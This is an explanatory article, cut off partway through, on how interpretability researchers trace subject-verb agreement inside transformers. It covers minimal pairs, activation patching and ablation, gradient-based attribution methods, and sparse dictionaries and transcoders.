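# Tracing grammatical number through a transformer with attribution graphs

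## Subject-verb agreement and how a transformer moves information

English verbs in the present tense change form to match the number of their subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linguists call this subject-verb agreement. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. To predict well, it has to reproduce this agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

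Researchers have used subject-verb agreement to study language models for about a decade. The rule is simple and the right answer is rarely in doubt, but a model can't find it from the last word alone. Early studies mostly scored models' answers. Later ones examined the internals of the network, now almost always a transformer, and tried to trace the subject's grammatical number from one part to the next. One tool for this is the attribution graph, which shows how a network's internal parts affect one another and the output for a single prompt.

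Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, break the problem into three steps. The model must register the subject's number, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form there. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is the second word and the prediction happens at the fifth, so the model must carry the plural information forward three words.

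### The trouble with the nearest noun

A simpler method is to make the verb agree with the most recent noun. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a small network to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. They used about 1.35 million problems from Wikipedia, each a sentence cut off just before a present-tense verb. A version that received only the common nouns, in order, was still wrong in just 4.2% of cases. Most English sentences are easy because the verb is often right next to its subject.

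The shortcut fails on nouns like "cabinet", called attractors, which stand between the subject and the verb and have the opposite number from the subject. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate of the nouns-only network rose to 46.4%, and a strict last-noun rule would fail every time. The network that read every word got 6.5% of these cases wrong with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. It was clearly using more than the order of the nouns, although attractors still raised its error rate several times over.

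Distance alone does much less harm. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, on sentences that separated subject and verb with either a pair of adverbs ("The father openly and deliberately avoids") or a phrase of the same length containing a noun ("The mother behind the cars approves"). The noun phrase weakened the model's preference for the right verb. The adverbs did not, and on one measure they strengthened it, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming.

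People are prone to attraction too. They read the verb faster in the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", because the plural "cabinets" makes "were" seem more acceptable. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) found the same effect in all eleven transformers they tested on sentences like these. With a singular subject, a plural attractor reduced the surprisal (negative log probability) of the wrong plural verb by 2.4 bits on average, making that verb about five times as probable. The correct verb can still be more probable, so a measure that only counts mistakes would miss most of the effect.

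### Minimal pairs and the agreement gap

To measure how a model handles grammar, researchers use minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the property under study. For example, "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ only in the number of the subject. Because "cabinet" is the same in both prompts, any difference in the model's output must come from the subject's number.

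The pairing also helps detect a model that favors one verb form regardless of the subject. Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model prefers "is" after the singular prompt and "are" after the plural one. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. Very early copies always preferred the singular verb. Such a model would be right about half the time if each prompt were scored separately, but it got less than 2% of pairs right.

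Accuracy still discards the margin by which the right form wins. The agreement gap keeps it:

gap = log p(form that fits the subject) − log p(form that does not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a probability of 0.12 and "is" a probability of 0.03. The remaining 0.85 goes to other words ("were", "in" and so on) and plays no part. With natural logarithms the gap is log 0.12 − log 0.03 = log 4, or about 1.39. A gap of zero would mean no preference, and a negative gap an agreement error. For the fully trained Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, Yao and colleagues report an average gap of 3.48, which corresponds to odds of roughly 32 to 1 for the right verb. It got 94.8% of pairs right, and its remaining errors fell on sentences with attractors. (They keep the two verbs in a fixed order, so in their notation the gap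 turns negative for the second prompt of a pair. With the fitting form always first, positive means correct for both.)

Average accuracy can hide changes in how a model handles agreement during training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small Pythia models through training and scored each combination of subject and attractor separately. At first the models nearly always preferred "is". Then accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with a plural attractor, but not for prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", where the attractor is singular. Accuracy fell for singular subjects with a plural attractor. The models had begun to follow the nearest noun. All the conditions improved together only after this stage. The overall average rose through much of this period and showed little sign that the models had been following the nearest noun.

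### From recurrent networks to transformers

Linzen and colleagues worked with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary of it. An LSTM trained specifically to predict number did well, with 0.83% errors overall and 17.6% even with four attractors. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and a far larger Google language model erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. They concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach the dependency. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon contradicted this in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, showing that LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction could handle long-distance agreement in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, including in nonsense sentences where meaning gives no help. According to the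 review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), they tested this by comparing the probabilities of the two verb forms after a sentence prefix, which is still the usual method.

*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested BERT, a transformer that fills in a blank within a sentence. BERT chose the right verb 96% to 97% of the time with one to four attractors. Goldberg was surprised, having expected transformers to fail because they don't process words one after another. The comparison with LSTMs is loose, because BERT also reads the words after the blank and had more training text. On hand-built sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, BERT scored 85%, level with people on a similar test, while an earlier LSTM scored 57%.

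### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" typically becomes five tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of learned numbers. If "key" and "keys" are each a single token, they have separate embeddings and the model has no access to the letter "s", so the information that "keys" is plural has to be in its embedding.

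Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, added made-up nouns to two Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text. They showed the models pictures of one creature or several, with captions that gave no hint of number, and adjusted only the embeddings of the new words. The models then chose the right verbs for these nouns more often than chance, even across three attractors, though less reliably than for familiar nouns. Because the rest of the network was unchanged, a suitable vector at the subject was enough to activate the existing agreement mechanism.

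From the embedding on, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in, so that at any position

final vector = embedding + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added

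Whatever a layer adds to the vector at a position stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention heads copy information between positions. A layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. For example, it can strengthen a plural signal at "keys" or turn a plural signal at "cabinet" into support for "are".

At the end, the unembedding compares the final vector with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total is the same for "are" and "is", so it drops out of the agreement gap:

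log p(are) − log p(is) = logit(are) − logit(is)

The gap is convenient for looking inside a model because it can be split by component. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector, which is itself the sum of the outputs of the embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs. Apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding, the gap is therefore the sum of one direct contribution from each of these components.

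### How a head moves number

Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, can predict the next token only from the current one. Both prompts of the minimal pair end in "cabinet", so the model would make the same prediction for both and would have to get one of them wrong. Adding MLPs would not help, because they also work on one position at a time. The number of "keys" can reach "cabinet" only through an attention head.

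A head at "cabinet" assigns a weight to its own position and to each earlier one, with the weights adding up to one. Its output is

output = sum over positions j of (weight on j) × W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed in training. If the head puts a weight of 0.8 on "keys", most of what it adds at "cabinet" is a transformed copy of information from "keys".

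The formula has two separable parts. The query-key part determines how much weight the head gives each position. The head computes a query vector at "cabinet" and a key vector at every position (unrelated to the word "keys" in the sentence), and gives more weight to positions where the two match well. The output-value part, the product W_O W_V, determines what information the head copies from those positions and in what form it arrives. Either part can fail while the other works. For example, a head that copies number correctly but attends to "cabinet" will pass on a singular and push the model toward "is", while a head that attends to "keys" but copies only the noun's topic won't help with agreement.

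Passing a head's output through the unembedding sometimes shows what the head has copied. Hanna did this in *Learning to Agree* for one head in Pythia-160M, a smaller model in the same family, on a sentence with a plural subject. The output raised the scores of "are" and "were", and also of the French and Dutch plural verb forms "sont" and "hebben".

Number information must pass through attention to get from the subject to the position where the verb is predicted, but it need not do so in one step or through a single head. One head could copy the plural from "keys" to "to", and a head in a later layer could copy it from there. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tested for such indirect routes in BERT by cutting attention links. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when the verb position couldn't attend to the subject, but by up to 40 when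 no token could, so much of the number information had travelled through other words. Finlayson and colleagues tried to trace agreement in GPT-2 to individual heads and found no consistent pattern.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A common way to look for grammatical number inside a model is to train a probe. The researcher records the residual stream at some position for many sentences and fits a simple classifier to predict "singular" or "plural" from it. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to intervene by changing the internal value and seeing whether the verb changes.

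Lasri and colleagues probed BERT for number and then erased the directions their probes used. One probe could read number almost perfectly from both nouns and verbs. Erasing its directions made BERT worse at agreement when done at the subject, but made little difference at the position of the missing verb. Erasing directions found by a probe trained on that position did make agreement worse. BERT apparently encodes number in separate directions for nouns and verbs, and a probe that works on both can still miss the encoding the model depends on.

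Other studies show a starker gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting the directions it used barely affected performance. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener, however, cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. The depth directions do still seem to help set the attention pattern. When they trained the same design on subject-verb agreement, blocking only the attention from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar mismatch for truthfulness, where the internal features that best matched a truthfulness probe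 were mostly not the ones that drove the model's answers.

The most convincing intervention on number reverses the model's choice of verb form instead of making it random. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) used probes to find a few directions in BERT that separate singular from plural, then pushed the internal vectors to the opposite side. In the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, this reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, whereas only destroying the number information should have reduced it to about 50%. The intervention did not harm predictions for words other than nouns and verbs, but the same intervention along random directions severely damaged them.

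A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the model may still use the direction at another position. Hao and Linzen first looked for BERT's number direction at the subject, and intervening on it had no effect in the last three layers. When they looked at the verb's position instead, intervening on the last layer reduced accuracy to 7.6%.

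## Finding the components that carry number by swapping and removing activations

Researchers use two main interventions to test whether a particular attention head or MLP matters for agreement. Activation patching replaces the component's output with the one that the same component produced on a different prompt. Ablation removes the output altogether. ("Activation" is the general term for any value a network computes on the way to its prediction.)

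### Swapping an activation between two prompts

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain head carries the subject's number to "cabinet". Testing this on the minimal pair takes three runs of the model:

1. Run "The keys to the cabinet" and store the head's output at "cabinet".
2. Run "The key to the cabinet" and record the agreement gap, here log p(is) − log p(are).
3. Run "The key to the cabinet" again, but replace the head's output at "cabinet" with the stored one. Let the later layers run as usual, and record the gap again with the verbs in the same order.

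The difference between the two gaps is the effect of the swap. If the head supplies most of the number information, the model will now prefer "are", even though the prompt contains "key". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect as

effect = m(singular prompt, with a replaced by its value on the plural prompt) − m(singular prompt)

where a is the activation and m is a measure of the model's preference between the two verbs.

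The method works on anything from a single neuron to the whole residual stream at one position. Before the first layer, swapping the whole stream at the second word is the same as replacing "key" with "keys", so it has the full effect. Swapping it at "cabinet" has no effect at that point, because the word is the same in both prompts. After the last layer, the swap at "cabinet" has the full effect, because the model predicts the verb from that vector alone. A researcher can repeat this swap after each layer to see where the number information arrives.

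The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Yao and colleagues therefore use only nouns whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens.

It also matters that the replacement is a value the model actually produces. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A feature here is a direction in the activations, found by a separately trained network. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value at the end of prompts like "The man that the dog sees". In ordinary runs, though, its value there did not depend on whether the subject was "man" or "men", so the model was evidently not using it to make the verb agree with that subject. Swapping the feature's value between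 the two prompts would have changed little, because the values were nearly the same.

### Removing an activation

Ablation needs only one prompt. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. If half of those prompts have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the average falls between the singular and plural activations and carries little information about number, but it keeps the part of the component's output that is common to all the prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a randomly chosen prompt.

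Setting activations to zero is the crudest choice. If a head adds the same vector on every prompt and later layers depend on it, zeroing the head removes that vector along with any number information, so the model may get worse at agreement for reasons unrelated to number. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer swapped values, citing the argument that zeros and averages both push a model into states it would never reach on real text. But on two tiny transformers built to run a known program, their search for the circuit did poorly with swapped values and recovered it perfectly with zeros.

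Replacing an activation with an average can also remove more than intended. When Yao and colleagues replaced the output of the first layer's MLP at the subject in Pythia-1B with an average, the probability of the correct verb typically fell by more than half. Doing the same to the MLP five layers later had almost no effect. The model may build the number signal in the first MLP, as they suggest, but the average also removes everything else this MLP contributes about the particular noun.

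### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues turn the two interventions into percentages. Necessity is the share of the agreement gap that disappears when a component is missing:

necessity = (normal gap − gap after ablation) / normal gap

Sufficiency is the share of the full shift between the two sentences that a swap produces:

sufficiency = (normal gap − gap after swap) / (normal gap − other sentence's gap)

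The gap is always calculated as "is" minus "are", so it is negative for the plural sentence if the model gets it right. In an example with invented numbers, the normal gap on "The key to the cabinet" is 4, and ablating a head reduces it to 1. The head's necessity is (4 − 1)/4 = 75%. If the gap on "The keys to the cabinet" is −4, and swapping in the head's output from that prompt moves the first gap to −2, the head's sufficiency is (4 − (−2))/(4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 75%. The swap changes the model's preference from about 55 to 1 for "is" to about 7 to 1 for "are".

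Necessity and sufficiency are measured on different scales. An ablation that leaves the model with no preference gives a necessity of 100%, but a swap that does the same gives a sufficiency of only 50%, because it has moved the preference only halfway to its value for the other sentence. High sufficiency also doesn't mean that the component could produce agreement by itself. The rest of the model runs as usual during the swap, and later layers may still have to turn the number signal into a preference for a verb.

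A component can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a model might have a main head that carries number and a backup head that takes over only when the main head's signal is missing. Ablating the main head activates the backup, so the gap might fall only from 4 to 3, a necessity of 25%. Swapping the main head's output gives the later layers a clear plural signal, so the backup stays inactive and the gap might fall to −2, a sufficiency of 75%.

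The opposite can happen with a component that helps the main head attend to the subject but doesn't carry number itself. Removing it might shrink the gap to 0.5, a necessity of 87.5%. But its output is the same for "key" and "keys", so swapping it changes nothing and its sufficiency is zero.

Yao and colleagues rank heads by the lower of the two scores, which puts both kinds of component far down the list. The top head in the fully trained Pythia-1B scores about two-thirds on each measure, and a weaker second head provides another route for number information. Both measures divide by the normal gap, so they work poorly when it is close to zero. Yao and colleagues therefore leave the earliest training checkpoints out of the ranking.

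Many other studies instead measure faithfulness, by ablating everything outside a proposed circuit and checking how much of the model's performance remains. This works better for a whole circuit than for a single head, because it is hard to decide what "everything outside" a single head should include.

### Path patching

Swapping a head's output at "cabinet" changes the input of every later component at that position, so an ordinary swap can't show whether the head acts on the verb directly or through, for example, an MLP two layers later. Path patching can separate these routes because it changes only what one component passes to another.

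A researcher can test a single connection between components because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose the connection runs from a head to a later MLP, both at "cabinet". In the singular run, the researcher subtracts the head's singular output from the sum and adds its plural output, but only in the copy that goes to this MLP. Every other component still receives the head's singular output. Any change in the agreement gap must then have come through this one connection. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Wang and colleagues used this technique to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized it to any number of paths.

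Yao and colleagues use a related method to see which head a neuron's signal passes through. They first swap a neuron at the subject and measure its sufficiency. Then they repeat the swap while holding a head's input from the subject at its original value, so that the signal can't get through that head:

sufficiency through the head = sufficiency of the neuron − sufficiency of the neuron with the head blocked

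If a neuron scores 10% normally and 3% with the head blocked, 7 percentage points of its effect went through that head. For neurons after the head, the test is reversed and swaps the head's activation while restoring the neuron's.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Skill Path* that path patching still tests one component or connection at a time and so misses dependencies between them. For example, if two heads can each carry the plural alone, removing either one changes little, so scoring them separately may make both look unimportant.

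### A verb-conjugation circuit in GPT-2 Small

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, applied these interventions to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small (12 layers of 12 heads). Each basic prompt is a name, such as "Alice", after which the model should prefer "walks" to "walk". Other prompts include a second subject ("Alice and Bob"), a negation, a pronoun, an opening word, the past tense or an irregular verb.

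Africa first swapped each head's output for its output on a contrasting prompt and ranked the heads by how much the preference between the verb forms changed. Starting from the top of the list, Africa then added heads to a circuit one by one, keeping those that improved its accuracy. Resample ablation disabled all the heads outside the circuit. (Africa calls the first step path patching, but it replaces whole head outputs, which is ordinary activation patching.)

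The circuit for the basic prompts has 12 heads in seven layers. The most influential head was in the last layer. The circuit chose the right verb 65% of the time, against 70% for the full model. Africa expanded the circuit to 23 heads for plural subjects, but its accuracy was only 53%, barely better than guessing between two forms. The full model reached 88%. With all the complications combined, the circuit grew to 125 of the model's 144 heads and was right 80% of the time, against 100% for the full model.

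These results are weak evidence of how GPT-2 handles number. All the basic prompts have singular subjects, so a circuit that always favored "walks" would get every one of them right. The plural prompts are the real test of number, and the circuit failed on them. Some of the other prompts don't test number at all. After "Surprisingly, Alice", for example, the choice is between "walks" and "walked", which differ in tense.

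The method also has problems. Africa left out the MLPs, although they may handle much of the processing of plurals. The search added heads one at a time, so it could have missed groups that only help together. Africa also warns against drawing conclusions from the settings where the circuit did badly. It is hard to tell what the heads are doing, because many in later layers attend mostly to the first token whatever the sentence, and in the basic prompts that token is the subject.

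Finlayson and colleagues had found no consistent pattern among GPT-2's heads either. The result is much clearer in Pythia-1B, where one head accounts for most of the effect, but the prompts used there also isolated number much better.

### Automated circuit search

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits, which was slow to do by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts at the model's output and works backward. At each component, it replaces the value on each incoming connection, one at a time, with the value from a contrasting prompt. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The connections left at the end form the circuit.

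"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC on behaviors whose circuits other researchers had already worked out. One was GPT-2 Small's tendency to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this behavior, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which the earlier researchers had also found. But its results depended heavily on the choice of contrasting prompts and the measure of success, and in one case on the order in which it tested the connections.

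ACDC's main practical problem was speed. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection, and that neither ACDC nor its successors explain what the components in a circuit represent, which people still have to work out.

Faster methods that estimate the effect of every swap at once have largely replaced ACDC for large searches, though Chen and colleagues, for example, still use it to prune the network before running their own analysis.

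### Attribution patching

The faster methods use gradients. The gradient of the agreement gap with respect to an activation is the rate at which the gap changes when the activation changes slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the difference between the activation's values on the two prompts:

estimated effect = (value on plural prompt − value on singular prompt) × gradient on singular prompt

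For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the singular prompt and 2.5 on the plural one, and the gradient is −0.3. The estimated effect of the swap is 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, a shift toward "are". For an activation made up of many numbers, such as a head's output, the method multiplies each number's change by its gradient and adds the products.

One run on each prompt gives all the differences, and a single backward pass, the computation used in training, gives all the gradients, so the method takes the same time for ten components as for a million. Pythia-1B has about 131,000 MLP neurons at each token position. Yao and colleagues report that one real ablation or swap takes one to two seconds over an evaluation set, so testing every neuron at one position separately would take 1.5 to 3 days. A gradient-based pass over the same neurons took about 40 seconds.

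Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to the connections between components. They ranked every connection by its estimated effect and kept the top ones. This recovered the known circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

Surprisingly, the estimates themselves were not very accurate. In the one model small enough to check, they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. The gradient is the slope at the starting point, and for the connections with the biggest errors, the real curve flattened out as the activation moved toward its new value. The paper recommends using gradients to narrow down the connections and then running ACDC on those that remain.

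Attribution patching also fails completely if the measure's gradient is zero at the unaltered model. ACDC's usual measure, the divergence from the original output, is zero there and can only go up, so its gradient is zero for every component. The agreement gap doesn't have this problem.

A more accurate version, based on integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two values. This takes more computation because each additional point needs its own forward and backward pass. Marks and colleagues used this version to find agreement circuits.

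### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but changes how that pass treats the network's nonlinear steps. Its method, relevance patching, multiplies the same difference in activations by a coefficient from this altered pass instead of the gradient.

GELU, the nonlinear function in many MLPs, shows why this can help. It multiplies its input x by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1 the gate is about 0.16, so the output is about −0.16. If a swap moves x from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1, to about 0.84. But the slope of GELU at −1 is about −0.08, so an ordinary gradient predicts a decrease of about 0.17. Relevance patching holds the gate at 0.16 and treats the step as multiplication by a constant, so it predicts an increase of about 0.32, which has the right sign but is still far too small.

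The method treats the rescaling step between layers in the same way, holding the scaling factor at its value from the forward run. It can also freeze the attention weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not do this in their tests, but Yao and colleagues did when they used the method to find agreement neurons. When the weights are frozen, the estimate ignores any effect a component has by changing where a head attends.

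To compare the methods, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. They measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with the effects of real swaps, where 1 is a perfect match. In each cell below, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
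|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

The improvement was large for the MLPs of the GPT-2 models, where ordinary gradients were almost useless. Estimates for attention outputs improved less in most models and got slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even relevance patching gave only a rough guide to the real effects.

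They also tried the method on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. It found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, with a fraction of the computation. Yao and colleagues made a similar comparison in Pythia-1B, and the two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons. They still use the scores only to choose candidates, which they then test with real ablations and swaps.

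### Plural features that gradients missed

The second stage, which uses real swaps, can rule out components whose gradient estimates were too high, but components whose estimates were too low never reach it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found several such underestimates while looking for the features that mark nouns as plural.

In Pythia-70M, they used ordinary gradients to pick the 60 most promising interventions for each type of sentence. For prompts like "The man in the park", this found three plural features in the first MLP. For prompts like "The man that the dog", where the next verb has to agree with "dog", it found only one of the three. But full-sized patches showed that the other two also had a strong effect on the verb in the second type of sentence. If they had studied only that type and relied on gradients, they would have missed those two features.

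The screening did worse in larger models. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B it missed important number features in the embeddings, especially for sentences of the second type. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore tested all 16,384 embedding features in Gemma and all 32,768 in Llama with real patches, and found additional number features in both. The same exhaustive search in Pythia-70M found no new ones, so checking only that model would not have revealed the problem.

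They suspect that gradients shrink as they travel back to the early layers, which would affect the embeddings most. Relevance patching might have found some of the missing features, but they didn't try it, and its weak results on Qwen2-7B suggest that it could miss some too. Testing everything is feasible for a few tens of thousands of features at one layer, but testing every feature at every layer and position takes much more computation. Solinsky and Pakhomov expect that larger models will need either far more of it or a better way to choose candidates.

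## Rewriting the network in terms of readable features

Swaps and ablations can show that a neuron affects the choice between "is" and "are", but not what the neuron represents. Neurons often have no single meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, choose a verb after prompts like "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron has high positive values at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and strongly negative values on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Another has one sign on certain Chinese names and the opposite sign on common English words like "all".

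Many researchers therefore describe a network in terms of features instead of neurons. They find the features by training a second network, a sparse dictionary, on the first network's activations.

### Why neurons have mixed meanings

A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives superposition as one likely reason such neurons exist. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

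As a toy example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts with these pairs of values:

- plural noun: (0.5, 0.87)
- food: (0.5, −0.87)
- law: (−1, 0)

The first neuron has the value 0.5 for both a plural noun and a food word, so its value alone is not enough to tell them apart. The values of the two neurons together identify the concept, as long as only one concept is present.

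### How a sparse dictionary separates them

A sparse dictionary has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which turns z back into a vector:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned. The function f sets most of the features to zero. One common choice for f, JumpReLU, keeps a value only if it exceeds that feature's learned threshold. Another, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values.

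In the toy example, the three patterns can serve as both the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns. A plural noun then scores 1 for plural, −0.5 for food and −0.5 for law. If f sets negative values to zero, only the plural feature stays active, and the decoder reproduces the original pair of values exactly.

The word "apples" is both plural and a food. If the layer adds the patterns for these two concepts, the neurons have the values (1, 0), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The dictionary activates the right two features but at half strength, so it reconstructs (0.5, 0) instead of (1, 0). Overlapping concepts interfere with each other, so the method works best when few of them are active at once.

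Real dictionaries have many more features than the vector has entries, often 32 times as many or more, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*. Training has to balance two goals. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, start from this loss for their dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

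A larger λ gives fewer active features, which makes each prompt easier to analyze but worsens the reconstruction. If λ is too small, a dictionary can reconstruct the vector well with hundreds of features that mean little individually. If λ is too large, the dictionary may leave out something the model uses, such as a weak plural signal. McDougall and colleagues released versions with targets between 10 and 150 active features per token.

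Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts where it is most active and the output words it promotes. Hanna and colleagues show a circuit for the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" and, next to it, a feature from Gemma-2 2B that seems to be active at the end of plural subjects.

Such labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. The same team wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. A model may likewise have many plural features, each for a different kind of noun or context.

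### Three kinds of dictionary

The main designs differ in what they read and what they try to reproduce.

| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place in the model | The same activations |
| Per-layer transcoder | What one MLP receives | What that MLP produces |
| Cross-layer transcoder | What the MLP at one layer receives | Part of what that MLP and every later MLP produce |

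A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains. Marks and colleagues built their agreement circuits from autoencoder features, but the model's own MLPs still lie between the features of one layer and those of the next, and an MLP's response to a feature depends on the rest of its input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so its features describe both what the MLP receives and what it does. Some transcoders also have a skip connection, a single matrix that models the linear part of the MLP's behavior.

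In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to ℓ:

reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over k = 1, …, ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) z_k

Here z_k holds the features that read from layer k, and W_dec(k→ℓ) is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ. For example, the third MLP's reconstruction is the sum of contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3.

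This design helps when a model repeats or strengthens the same information over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in the first layer. In the graphs they compared for a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

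The drawback of a cross-layer transcoder is its size. For a 16-layer model, it needs 136 decoder matrices, compared with 16 for per-layer transcoders, because each layer needs one decoder for itself and one for each later layer.

### The replacement model

A replacement model is the original transformer with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of every MLP's output. The attention heads work as usual. Errors can build up from layer to layer, because a poor reconstruction in an early layer gives later layers inputs unlike those the dictionary was trained on.

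In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported results for cross-layer transcoders trained on a small 18-layer model. The largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model built from it had the same most probable next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

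The 50% figure comes from fairly hard cases, tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. The figure is also a poor measure of how well the replacement model preserves number agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", both models might rank "are" first even though the agreement gap had shrunk from 3 to 0.5 in the replacement model, or the replacement model might rank "in" first and keep the gap intact.

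### The local replacement model

A model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model to fit one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on "The keys to the cabinet". Store its attention weights, its MLP outputs and its normalization denominators, the numbers it divides by when it rescales a vector.
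2. Run the replacement model on the same prompt, with the attention weights and denominators frozen at their stored values.
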